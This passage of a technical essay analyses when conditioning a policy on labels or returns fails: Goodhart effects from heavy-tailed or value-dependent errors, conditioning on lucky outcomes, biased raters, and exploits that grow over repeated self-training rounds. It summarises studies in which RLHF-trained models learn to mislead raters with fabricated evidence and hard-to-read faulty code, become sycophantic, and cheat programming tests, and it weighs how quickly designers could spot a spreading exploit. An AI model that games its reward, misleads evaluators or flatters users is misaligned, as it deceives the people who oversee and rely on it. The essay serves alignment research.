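The top tenth of any normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the top tenth of the labels averages 1.755 × 1.41 = 2.48. Value and error contribute equally, so the true value averages only 1.24. A user who requests the top tenth therefore gets half the labeled value on average. That is still much better than the baseline's average of 0, and a stricter request gets better results. The top 1% has an average label of 3.77 and an average true value of 1.88.

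This pattern holds only if large errors are very rare. Suppose instead that 99% of the labels are exact, but a software fault adds a random number between 1,000 and 9,000 to the other 1%, whatever their true value.

| Request | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Top 5% | 1.46 | 1.72 |
| Top 2% | 1.71 | 1.33 |
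| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0 |

The faulty labels always rank highest, so they make up all of the top 1% but only a tenth of the top 10%. They do little harm in the top 10%, but in the top 1% the true value is no better than the baseline's.

### When the largest errors dominate

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of steadily raising the threshold for an acceptable label depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it being larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

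If value and error are independent, there are two main cases:

- If the error is heavy-tailed and the value is not, the average true value of the selected trajectories falls back to the baseline's average.
- If the error is light-tailed and the value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

The exact conditions are slightly stronger. In both cases the value must have a finite mean. For the heavy-tailed result, the error must be "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. The value's tail must also be thinner than the error's by more than a linear factor, so that for some p > 1

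tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

For the light-tailed result, P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) must shrink to 0, which is true of normal errors.

The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a very high label. If value and error are both normally distributed, a label of 8 most likely combines a value near 4 with an error near 4, because an 8 from either one alone is far rarer than two 4s. With a heavy-tailed error, a single huge error is the more likely explanation, and in that case the value can be anything.

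A request for a fixed percentile never reaches either limit, because its threshold doesn't move. If value and error are independent, such a request also can't lower the average true value below the baseline's, because for any given error, a minimum label can only remove the trajectories with the lowest values.

Requesting the highest label on record is different, because that label becomes rarer as the dataset grows. In the example with the software fault, collecting more data would make this request worse, because the highest of 10 labels is faulty about 10% of the time, while the highest of 1,000 is almost certain to be faulty.

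Reward maximisation has the same weakness, and a KL penalty doesn't necessarily remove it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the baseline, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline. Suppose the baseline has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a text that the reward model overrates by a million points. A policy that writes this text once in 100,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the baseline, raises the average reward by 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Requesting the top half of outputs produces a much larger divergence, 0.69 nats, but at most doubles how often the text appears.

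The proof shows that such policies exist but does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have diverged from the original policy by about 13 nats and gained about 0.02 points.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

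If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, stronger optimisation should keep raising the true reward. But in experiments by Leo Gao and others, the true reward eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and value are not independent.

One of their examples shows how little dependence it takes. True value is normal, and labels are exact for trajectories with a value below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre ones in between, the error has a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every value, so the labels are unbiased. But a mediocre trajectory with a lucky error now reaches a very high label more often than an excellent trajectory does, so as the threshold rises, the selected trajectories are nearly all mediocre. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0. By our calculation it is 1, because the selection favours the best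 of the mediocre trajectories, but either way it stops growing.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, drop the assumption of independence. If value and error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half the threshold, consistent with the calculation for the top tenth. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that value varies more than error, which guarantees a positive result. Without that assumption, the result can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, raising the threshold by one point lowers the true value by a quarter of a point. Exponential weighting of the same labels would also lower the true value, so reward maximisation with a KL penalty has the same problem.

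A negative covariance means that worse trajectories tend to be more overrated. The courier app's labels have this kind of error, because leaving a parcel at the nearest door saves time for another delivery and still counts as a success.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which the worst trajectories tend to have the largest errors. True value is never negative and averages 1 without selection. With one choice of parameters, requesting the top 1 in 400 labels lowers that average to about 1/400.

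The errors described so far recur whenever the same trajectory is rated, so a reward model trained on the labels could learn them too. Other errors change each time someone rates the same behaviour. A reward model can average these out over many similar recordings, but a policy conditioned on the raw ratings can't, because its training doesn't distinguish an overly generous rating from any other high one. The same is true when the rating is accurate but the outcome depended on chance.

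### Asking for a lucky outcome

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can’t Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a choice between three actions.

| Action | Possible returns, equally likely | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 5 or −15 | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6 | −2.5 |
| Safe choice | Always 1 | 1 |

The demonstrators choose at random, so a plain clone averages −2.17. If the user asks for the highest recorded return, which is 5, the policy always takes the large gamble, because every trajectory with that return includes it. The policy then averages −5, which is worse than the clone.

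Asking for a return of 1 gives a better result, but still a poor one. The safe choice always returns 1 and the small gamble does so half the time, so the policy takes the small gamble in a third of its attempts and averages −0.17. When asked for any positive return, it gambles half the time and averages about −1.4. More data would not help, because these figures are already calculated for a perfect model. The problem is that the selected recordings include only the gambles that won.

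As Rawat puts it, conditioning on a high return generally favours actions with a high upper tail, not a high average. Suppose a courier robot can take a short cut through a building site, which allows 9 deliveries half the time and 1 otherwise, or a main road, which always allows 7. The short cut averages 5, but a robot asked for 9 will always take it.

Value-based methods estimate the average return of each action, so they can avoid this mistake. When Paster and colleagues trained policies on recordings of the three-action game, Conservative Q-Learning reached the maximum average return of 1, while the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at its best target return.

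They also tested a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a 128 tile. The Decision Transformer won 57% of games and Conservative Q-Learning 70%. Increasing the data from 5% of the recordings to all 5 million steps did not help the Decision Transformer. In Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, however, the Decision Transformer's best score in their table was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Conservative Q-Learning. (Their text gives a much lower figure for the Decision Transformer, at most 0.2.)

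Most earlier tests didn't reveal the problem because they used simulated robots and Atari games, which involve little or no chance. Writing a single answer also involves little chance, since each word the model chooses is just added to the text. Conversation involves much more because the other person's reply is unpredictable.

### When conditioning works despite chance

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a conditioned policy comes close to the requested return if the demonstrators achieve it often enough, chance has little effect on what each step leads to, and the target drops by each reward the policy earns. Their bound has the same form as the one for requests that combine a return and a cost. With H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the target by at most ε × (1/α + 2) × H², where α is again the smallest probability that the demonstrators achieve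 exactly the requested return, and ε is the largest probability that a step turns out differently from usual.

If chance plays no part after the start, ε is 0 and the policy gets the return the user asked for. In a long task, even a small ε can make the guarantee useless. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall over ten steps is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps the bound is 120, which is more than the highest possible return.

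Two of their examples show that the bound can't be much tighter in general. In one, one action always returns 0.99, and a gamble returns 1 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise. Conditioning on a return of 1 always selects the gamble, though conditioning on 0.99 would fix the problem.

In the other example, no target return fixes the problem. A good action returns 1 with a probability of 99%, but the demonstrators take it only 1% of the time. Otherwise they take a bad action that returns 1 with a probability of 1%. Half of the recorded returns of 1 therefore come from the bad action, and a policy conditioned on a return of 1 chooses the bad action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, far below the 0.99 it would get by always taking the good action but far above the demonstrators' 0.02.

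Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that some improvement is guaranteed when the label marks success or failure and success is what the designer wants. An exactly conditioned policy then never succeeds less often than the demonstrators, even under chance. In any situation, the relative improvement from conditioning one action is

(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their average success rate)²

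The improvement over the demonstrators can be tiny. Suppose two slot machines pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the demonstrators use them equally often. Conditioning on a payout raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, whereas always using the better machine would give 50.5%.

This guarantee is consistent with the gambling example, where asking for a return of 5 raises its frequency from one attempt in six to one in two. The harm comes from treating a return of 5 as success when the designer wants a high average return. Russo warns that setting a threshold on the return in this way can increase the improvement but may also conflict with the true objective.

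A designer could avoid the conflict by labelling each recording a success with a probability that rises linearly with its return, from 0 at −15 to 1 at 5. The success rate then rises linearly with the average return, so by Russo's theorem conditioning on success can't lower the average return. In the gambling example, the average would rise from −2.17 to −1.69. This is safer than conditioning on a return of 5, but the policy would still gamble 58% of the time.

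By Russo's formula, the relative improvement from conditioning on success equals the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one. A designer can therefore estimate the improvement by comparing the two policies' action probabilities, without running either policy again. A small divergence is a warning sign that conditioning has barely improved the policy.

### Labels that depend only on the actions

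Paster and colleagues propose conditioning on something that the policy's actions determine. In the gambling example, this means labelling each recording with the average return of the action taken, instead of the return that happened to follow. The labels become −5, −2.5 and 1, and a policy conditioned on 1 always takes the safe action.

In longer tasks, two trajectories rarely contain the same actions, so the method, called ESPER, has to learn which ones to average over:

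1. One network sorts the trajectories into groups. It learns to make the groups useful for predicting the demonstrator's actions but useless for predicting how the environment will respond.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy trains on the recorded actions, with these averages as labels.

The first step prevents the network from grouping lucky trajectories together, because knowing that a trajectory was lucky would help predict the environment. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a conditioned policy can reliably achieve a goal from the recordings only if knowing the goal does not help predict the environment.

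ESPER and Conservative Q-Learning both achieved the maximum return in the gambling game, ahead of the third method. ESPER beat both other methods in Connect Four, where it scored 0.99, and in 2048, where it won 81% of games. It needs a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the grouping that the network happens to learn.

The remedy makes the method less simple, because an average return is a kind of value estimate. RECAP already does something similar with its advantage labels for robots. Its label for an action isn't affected by luck more than a second after the action, but luck within that second can still affect it.

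### Ratings record what the rater believed

A rater can only report how good an answer seems. Suppose a model's answers to hard questions fall into three groups, and a user conditions the model on approval.

| Answers | Share before | Chance of approval | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 76% |
| Wrong but convincing | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| Obviously wrong | 20% | 5% | 1% |

After conditioning on approval, the model is right more often, so approval is a useful label. But its remaining mistakes are mostly convincing ones. The rater would catch only 24% of them, compared with 58% of the wrong answers before conditioning.

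More raters would not solve this. If 101 people with the same approval rates voted independently on each answer, the majority would almost always approve both the right answers and the convincing wrong ones. Conditioning on the majority's approval would remove the obvious mistakes, but 25% of the answers would still be wrong.

As with votes among demonstrators, averaging ratings removes scattered mistakes but not a bias that many raters share, even if they never influence each other. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could cause such a bias. They propose ways to test this but have not yet shown that it happens.

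There is better evidence that raters favour certain features of an answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were and preferred answers that agreed with the user. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and missed errors as a result.

### What happens when models train on approval

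*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence with human raters. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people up to three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They trained one question-answering model on ratings for that task and another on general preferences from a public website. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

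| Task | Change in approval | Change in raters' error rate | Change in approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task ratings | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' tests.

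*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, an increase of 48%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language measured, including weasel words and unverified claims.

These models learned by maximising reward, so the results show that reward maximisation shares the problem, but they don't measure how much harm conditioning would do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain why reward maximisation has this problem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using the tendency of models to agree with a user's false belief. A method that favours high-reward answers makes agreement more common if agreement is over-represented among those answers. For 30% to 40% of the prompts they tested, public reward models gave a higher average score to answers that endorsed the user's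 mistake than to answers that corrected it. Choosing the best of a larger number of answers made agreement more common on these prompts and rarer on the others.

If raters approve 60% of the answers that endorse a mistake and 50% of those that correct it, conditioning on approval multiplies the ratio of agreeing to correcting answers by 1.2. That factor depends only on the average approval rates. Under strong reward maximisation, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even when correction scores higher on average. Conditioning on yes-or-no approval avoids that danger, but it still favours whichever kind of answer raters approve more often.

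How strongly raters prefer agreeable answers depends on who they are and how they rate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets of human comparisons endorsed the user's claims. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user's claim was true.

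For false claims about moral or personal matters, the three differences were 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3 points. The 23.4 came from a dataset of votes by members of the public who compare chatbots, and the −2.3 came from a project that recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. So people don't always reward flattery, and a designer can reduce the problem by choosing raters and instructions carefully.

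Replacing human raters with an AI judge may make the problem worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The judge that praised short answers until they became too short to solve maths problems had a similar fault, and the model trained with it did learn by conditioning.

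Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common than in the original model. A designer who uses conditioning could instead label this agreement separately, then request answers that have high approval but don't endorse a false belief. Both approaches need a reliable way to detect these endorsements, which requires someone to know which beliefs are false.

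## Repeated rounds of training and requests beyond the data

A policy trained once on human recordings can do little beyond what the demonstrators did. A designer who wants more can let the policy act, label the new trajectories, add them to the training data and train again, as the Online Decision Transformer does. Each round is still imitation, which limits the optimisation pressure in that round, but the pressure builds up over several rounds. A designer can also ask for a score higher than any in the data, but then the data don't determine what the policy will do.

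### How the pressure builds up

A request for the top fraction q can make a trajectory up to 1/q times as likely. If the policy's output then replaces the data, the next round can multiply the trajectory's probability by up to 1/q again, so three rounds with q = 0.1 can make it up to 1,000 times as likely. For a perfect network with exact labels, those three rounds are equivalent to one request for the top 0.1% of the human recordings, because each round keeps the top tenth of its data.

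This happens because the threshold rises as the data improve. A designer could instead fix it at the score that marked the top tenth of the human recordings. A perfect policy would meet that threshold after one round, so the limit would hold, but further rounds would not improve the policy. A compromise is to use several rounds and select less strictly in each. Three rounds at the top 46% have the same combined limit as one at the top 10%.

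Even a fixed request builds up pressure if ratings vary. If reviewers praise trajectory τ with probability P(c | τ), then after t rounds of asking for praise, its probability is proportional to

π₀(τ) × P(c | τ)ᵗ

Over repeated rounds of training, a mild preference for short answers can keep making them shorter. After ten rounds, the likelihood of an answer that reviewers praise 60% of the time, relative to one they praise 50% of the time, has grown by a factor of 6.2.

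*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar loop on image-generation websites. A model generates K images, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. One round multiplies an image's probability by less than K, so the limit for picking one of ten is about the same as for asking for the top 10%. When K is large, t rounds have the same effect as RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. If each new model trains only on the picks, the models converge on the highest-reward images the original model could produce.

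In one experiment, a program picked the pictures and favoured planes, and within ten rounds the model produced almost nothing else. In another, the program favoured any picture that a classifier recognised with confidence. It did not explicitly favour any of the ten kinds of object, but their shares still became more and more unequal.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for a method that repeatedly imitates its own trajectories, giving more weight to those with high returns. Without the approximations that a neural network introduces, the method converges to the best possible policy, so a process made up entirely of imitation can fully maximise return.

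*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) is the closest practical test of repeated return conditioning. The researchers wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text. They rated its output with an automatic scorer, sorted the texts into fifths by score, and gave each fifth its own tag. The model trained on all the tagged texts under a KL penalty, then wrote new ones with the tag for the least toxic fifth in its input. The researchers added these to the pool for the next round.

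On the researchers' validation prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic was 18.3% when all the training texts came from the original model. It fell to 3.5% when the conditioned model supplied new texts in each round. Training only on the best fifth of the texts lowered it to 1.4%, but made the output less fluent and much less varied.

People also rated the Quark model's text as less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They rated it less toxic than text from a model trained with PPO in 12% of comparisons on the same kind of prompt, and more toxic in another 12%, although Quark's automatic scores were slightly better.

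### Keeping some of the data human

One proposed safeguard is to keep a fixed share of the training data human, such as half. Let h be that share, and let M be an upper limit on how many times larger any trajectory's share of the data has become since the start. M begins at 1. A policy that asks for the top fraction q can raise the factor to M/q in its own output, so after mixing in the human data, the new limit is

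M′ = h + (1 − h) × M/q

Suppose 0.1% of human trajectories are harmful and always score highest, and the user always asks for the top 10%. The table shows how much of the policy's output is harmful after each round.

| Human share of the data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.5% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
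| 80% | 1% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 13.6% | 100%, in round 7 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 100%, in round 111 |
| 95% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Keeping half the data human therefore delays the takeover by only one round. M stays finite only if (1 − h)/q is less than 1, so h must exceed 1 − q. When the request is for the top 10%, more than 90% of the data must be human. Keeping half the data human is enough only when the request covers more than the top half.

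Ferbach and colleagues' results lead to the same threshold. They prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, under a condition equivalent to a human share above 1 − 1/K. With K = 10 and 95% human data, the limit is 0.64 nats, which is the logarithm of 1.9, the largest value M can reach.

This calculation assumes the worst case. A harm unrelated to the score would stay at 0.1% however many rounds the designer ran. But the formula also applies to good behaviour. An excellent strategy that began as rare as the harm would also level off at 1.9% of the output, so a human share large enough to guarantee safety would prevent most of the improvement that the extra rounds were meant to bring.

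Restarting from the original network each round, as RECAP does with its pre-trained model, doesn't change this calculation. It stops faults from building up in the network, but the data still contains the policy's earlier output.

The calculation also assumes that the raters' standards stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users whose tastes drift towards whatever the system shows them. Without reference data, almost any output can become the only one the system produces if it starts with a large enough lead, and users come to prefer it. With enough reference data in every round, the system always reaches the same mix of outputs, wherever it started.

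Human data offer less protection if some raters are hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's website. If these choices conflict with what real users like, the paper's guarantee of improvement fails. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

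### New behaviour needs new labels

A policy can't improve by copying its own output without new information about quality. Suppose it generates whole trajectories and trains on them with no new scores. Each trajectory pushes the policy to make that trajectory more likely, but on average the pushes cancel:

Σ π(τ) × ∇ log π(τ) = ∇ Σ π(τ) = 0

Here ∇ is the direction in which training would change the network's parameters. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any real improvement has to come from the environment's response to the policy's actions and from somebody's judgement of the result.

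Labelling therefore continues as long as the policy is improving, which reduces the advantage of labels over a reward function. People can still judge each new trajectory afterwards, but every round adds more of them, and they look less and less like the human ones. In Lu and colleagues' algorithm, each round generates and scores a new text for every training prompt, and the toxicity task had 85,000 prompts. They used an automatic scorer, as most designers would at that scale, and this brings back a reward function.

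Even with fresh rewards, repeated rounds of return-conditioned training can improve a model slowly or not at all. In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) trained the Online Decision Transformer through practice on simulated walking and running tasks, and compared it with a version that also learned to estimate the value of actions and adjusted its own actions to raise the estimate.

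| Recordings used at the start | Online Decision Transformer | With value estimates added |
|---|---|---|
| Random cheetah | 2.2 | 59.4 |
| Random hopper | 29.1 | 76.1 |
| Mediocre hopper | 97.8 | 89.1 |
| Average over 12 datasets | 55.1 | 88.4 |

They explain the difference with a task whose only action is a number between −1 and 1. The reward peaks at 0, but all the recorded actions are near −1 or 1, where the reward is low. A return-conditioned policy learns which action went with each recorded reward, but not whether a slightly larger or smaller action would have earned more, so it has no direction in which to search. In their experiment it never found the peak, while a method with value estimates found it quickly.

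Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, start with a Decision Transformer trained on recordings, then improve it through practice using only versions of GRPO and PPO, without further imitation. It outperforms earlier online Decision Transformers. To make this work, they had to stop relabelling each new trajectory with the return it achieved. The policy often achieved much less than the high return requested, so the new label misstated the request it had acted on.

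A designer who wants the best performance therefore has a strong incentive to bring back reward maximisation, with its risks, in the practice phase.

### Gradual or sudden change

If a policy discovers a harmful way to score highly, designers need time to notice it before it becomes common. Supporters and critics of repeated conditioning disagree about whether designers would have that time.

Suppose the system stores its last 10,000 trajectories and conditions its policy on a score in the top 5%. If it finds by chance an exploit that scores far above everything else, that exploit is one of 500 trajectories in the top 5%. Supporters argue that a policy that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely.

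Critics reply that a network doesn't keep a list of past trajectories. If scores have clustered around 100 and one trajectory gets 10,000, the network might learn that the range of possible scores is different from what it had seemed, and could then change its behaviour at once. Critics also point out that an agent trying to hit a particular score might choose the exploit because it gives more control over the result.

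Supporters answer that this describes a different kind of agent. A return-conditioned policy learns to imitate past trajectories with a given score and doesn't look for ways to obtain that score. The software also stores real trajectories, trains on them repeatedly, and can calculate the top 5% from them without relying on the network's estimate.

The supporters are right about what the training loss favors, but their argument applies to a network that fits the data well. Nobody has proved that a real network will raise the probability of an exploit only in proportion to the exploit's share of the data.

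The argument also covers only one way of choosing the target. If the user asks for the highest score on record, or gives high targets exponentially more weight, even a perfect network could switch to the exploit at once. A target that falls as rewards come in adds another risk, because if the policy is far behind with little time left, the only recordings with enough reward from that point on may be ones that show the exploit.

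Even in the supporters' example, the change is gradual only briefly. If each round replaces all 10,000 trajectories, the exploit's share of the policy's output is 0.2% in the first round, 4% in the second, 80% in the third and 100% in the fourth. Someone who reads 100 random trajectories per round has an 18% chance of seeing it in the first round and a 98% chance in the second. Reading the few highest-scoring trajectories would reveal it immediately. So a designer who checks every round could probably step in, but not one who lets four rounds run unattended.

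The best measurements of how exploits spread come from ordinary reinforcement learning. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in *SimHack* in which language models could pass programming tests by cheating. They noted the first training step at which a model cheated in at least half of its attempts. A model that cheated more often at the start didn't necessarily reach this point sooner. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

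Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that learns from a few small runs and predicts when cheating will take over in other runs. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for a prediction based on five real runs of the same kind. Ordering problems with the simulator let models train 96.6% longer before cheating took over. Nobody seems to have measured this for a return-conditioned policy, but the method would suit this debate well.

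### Experiments that could settle it

Supporters of repeated conditioning have proposed several experiments, but researchers have properly run only one. Yan and colleagues trained the Online Decision Transformer for longer and on more tasks, and it did not outperform other methods.

A second proposal is to optimise against a fixed reward model and measure how quickly its score diverges from human judgement. Lu and colleagues did something close to this by repeatedly asking for outputs in the top fifth by a fixed automatic score. But they added a KL penalty and used human ratings only to compare the finished model with other methods, so their results don't show when, or whether, the score and human judgement diverged.

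A third test would use small grid worlds in which humans demonstrate a task properly although a shortcut scores higher. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an early, similar test. Some squares had a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A quantilizing agent collected about as much displayed reward as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and much more true reward, though its results varied more. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trains language models on a well-known set of safety grid worlds, but by direct reward optimisation. Neither study trained a return-conditioned policy on human examples and then let it practise.

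The remaining two questions are whether repeated conditioning can reach superhuman scores on Atari games and how quickly it would find the Q*bert loophole. There seems to be no published result on either. D-REX did find the loophole, but by maximising a learned reward.

### Scores that no recording earned

A user can also request a higher return than any recording achieved. In the formula for the ideal policy, P(g | s, a) and P(g | s) are then both 0, so their ratio is undefined. The limit of 1/q fails too, because q is 0. The network still produces an action, but the action depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from its data.

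Policies can perform poorly when asked for returns beyond those in their training data. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) asked policies for expert returns, often far above any in the recordings, instead of tuning the target for each dataset. On one set of cheetah recordings, the small network designed by Emmons and colleagues scored −0.4, slightly worse than random behaviour.

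The Decision Transformer usually coped better, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected this was because it can ignore the target. To test this, they merged each target with the observed situation so that the network could not separate them. Its performance then collapsed too when the target was too high. Insensitivity to the target therefore gives some protection against impossible requests, although it also stops users from choosing an intermediate score.

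Their remedy has two parts. First, training uses high-return trajectories more often. Second, for trajectories in the top 5%, the software sometimes raises the target above the highest return on record, while the network is still trained to predict the recorded action. The network thereby learns to respond to an impossible request with the best behaviour in its training data. The first part alone didn't prevent the collapse.

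With both parts, the cheetah's score rose from −0.4 to 40.4. Across nine datasets, the small network's average rose from 64.6 to 76.5 and the Decision Transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9. The remedy makes the policy more predictable, but if the highest-scoring recordings contain an exploit, the policy will also usually use that exploit when asked for a very high return.

Later work suggests that the problem gets worse as requests become more ambitious. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee contains the term 1/α, where α is the chance that the demonstrators achieve the requested return. For returns that can take only separate values, such as whole numbers, Yan and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this term grows at least as fast as the square of the requested return once the request exceeds the highest recorded return. Doubling the requested return would then make the guarantee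 roughly four times looser.

A request can also become impossible partway through an episode. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (Ding, Che and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot climbing stairs. After one bad step, it can no longer reach the top in time, so the remaining target matches no recording and the robot may get stuck. The paper's method estimates at every step which returns are still possible, then sets the target to one in the top fraction of those. This keeps the request realistic, but repeatedly selecting from the top fraction can build up optimisation pressure within a single episode.
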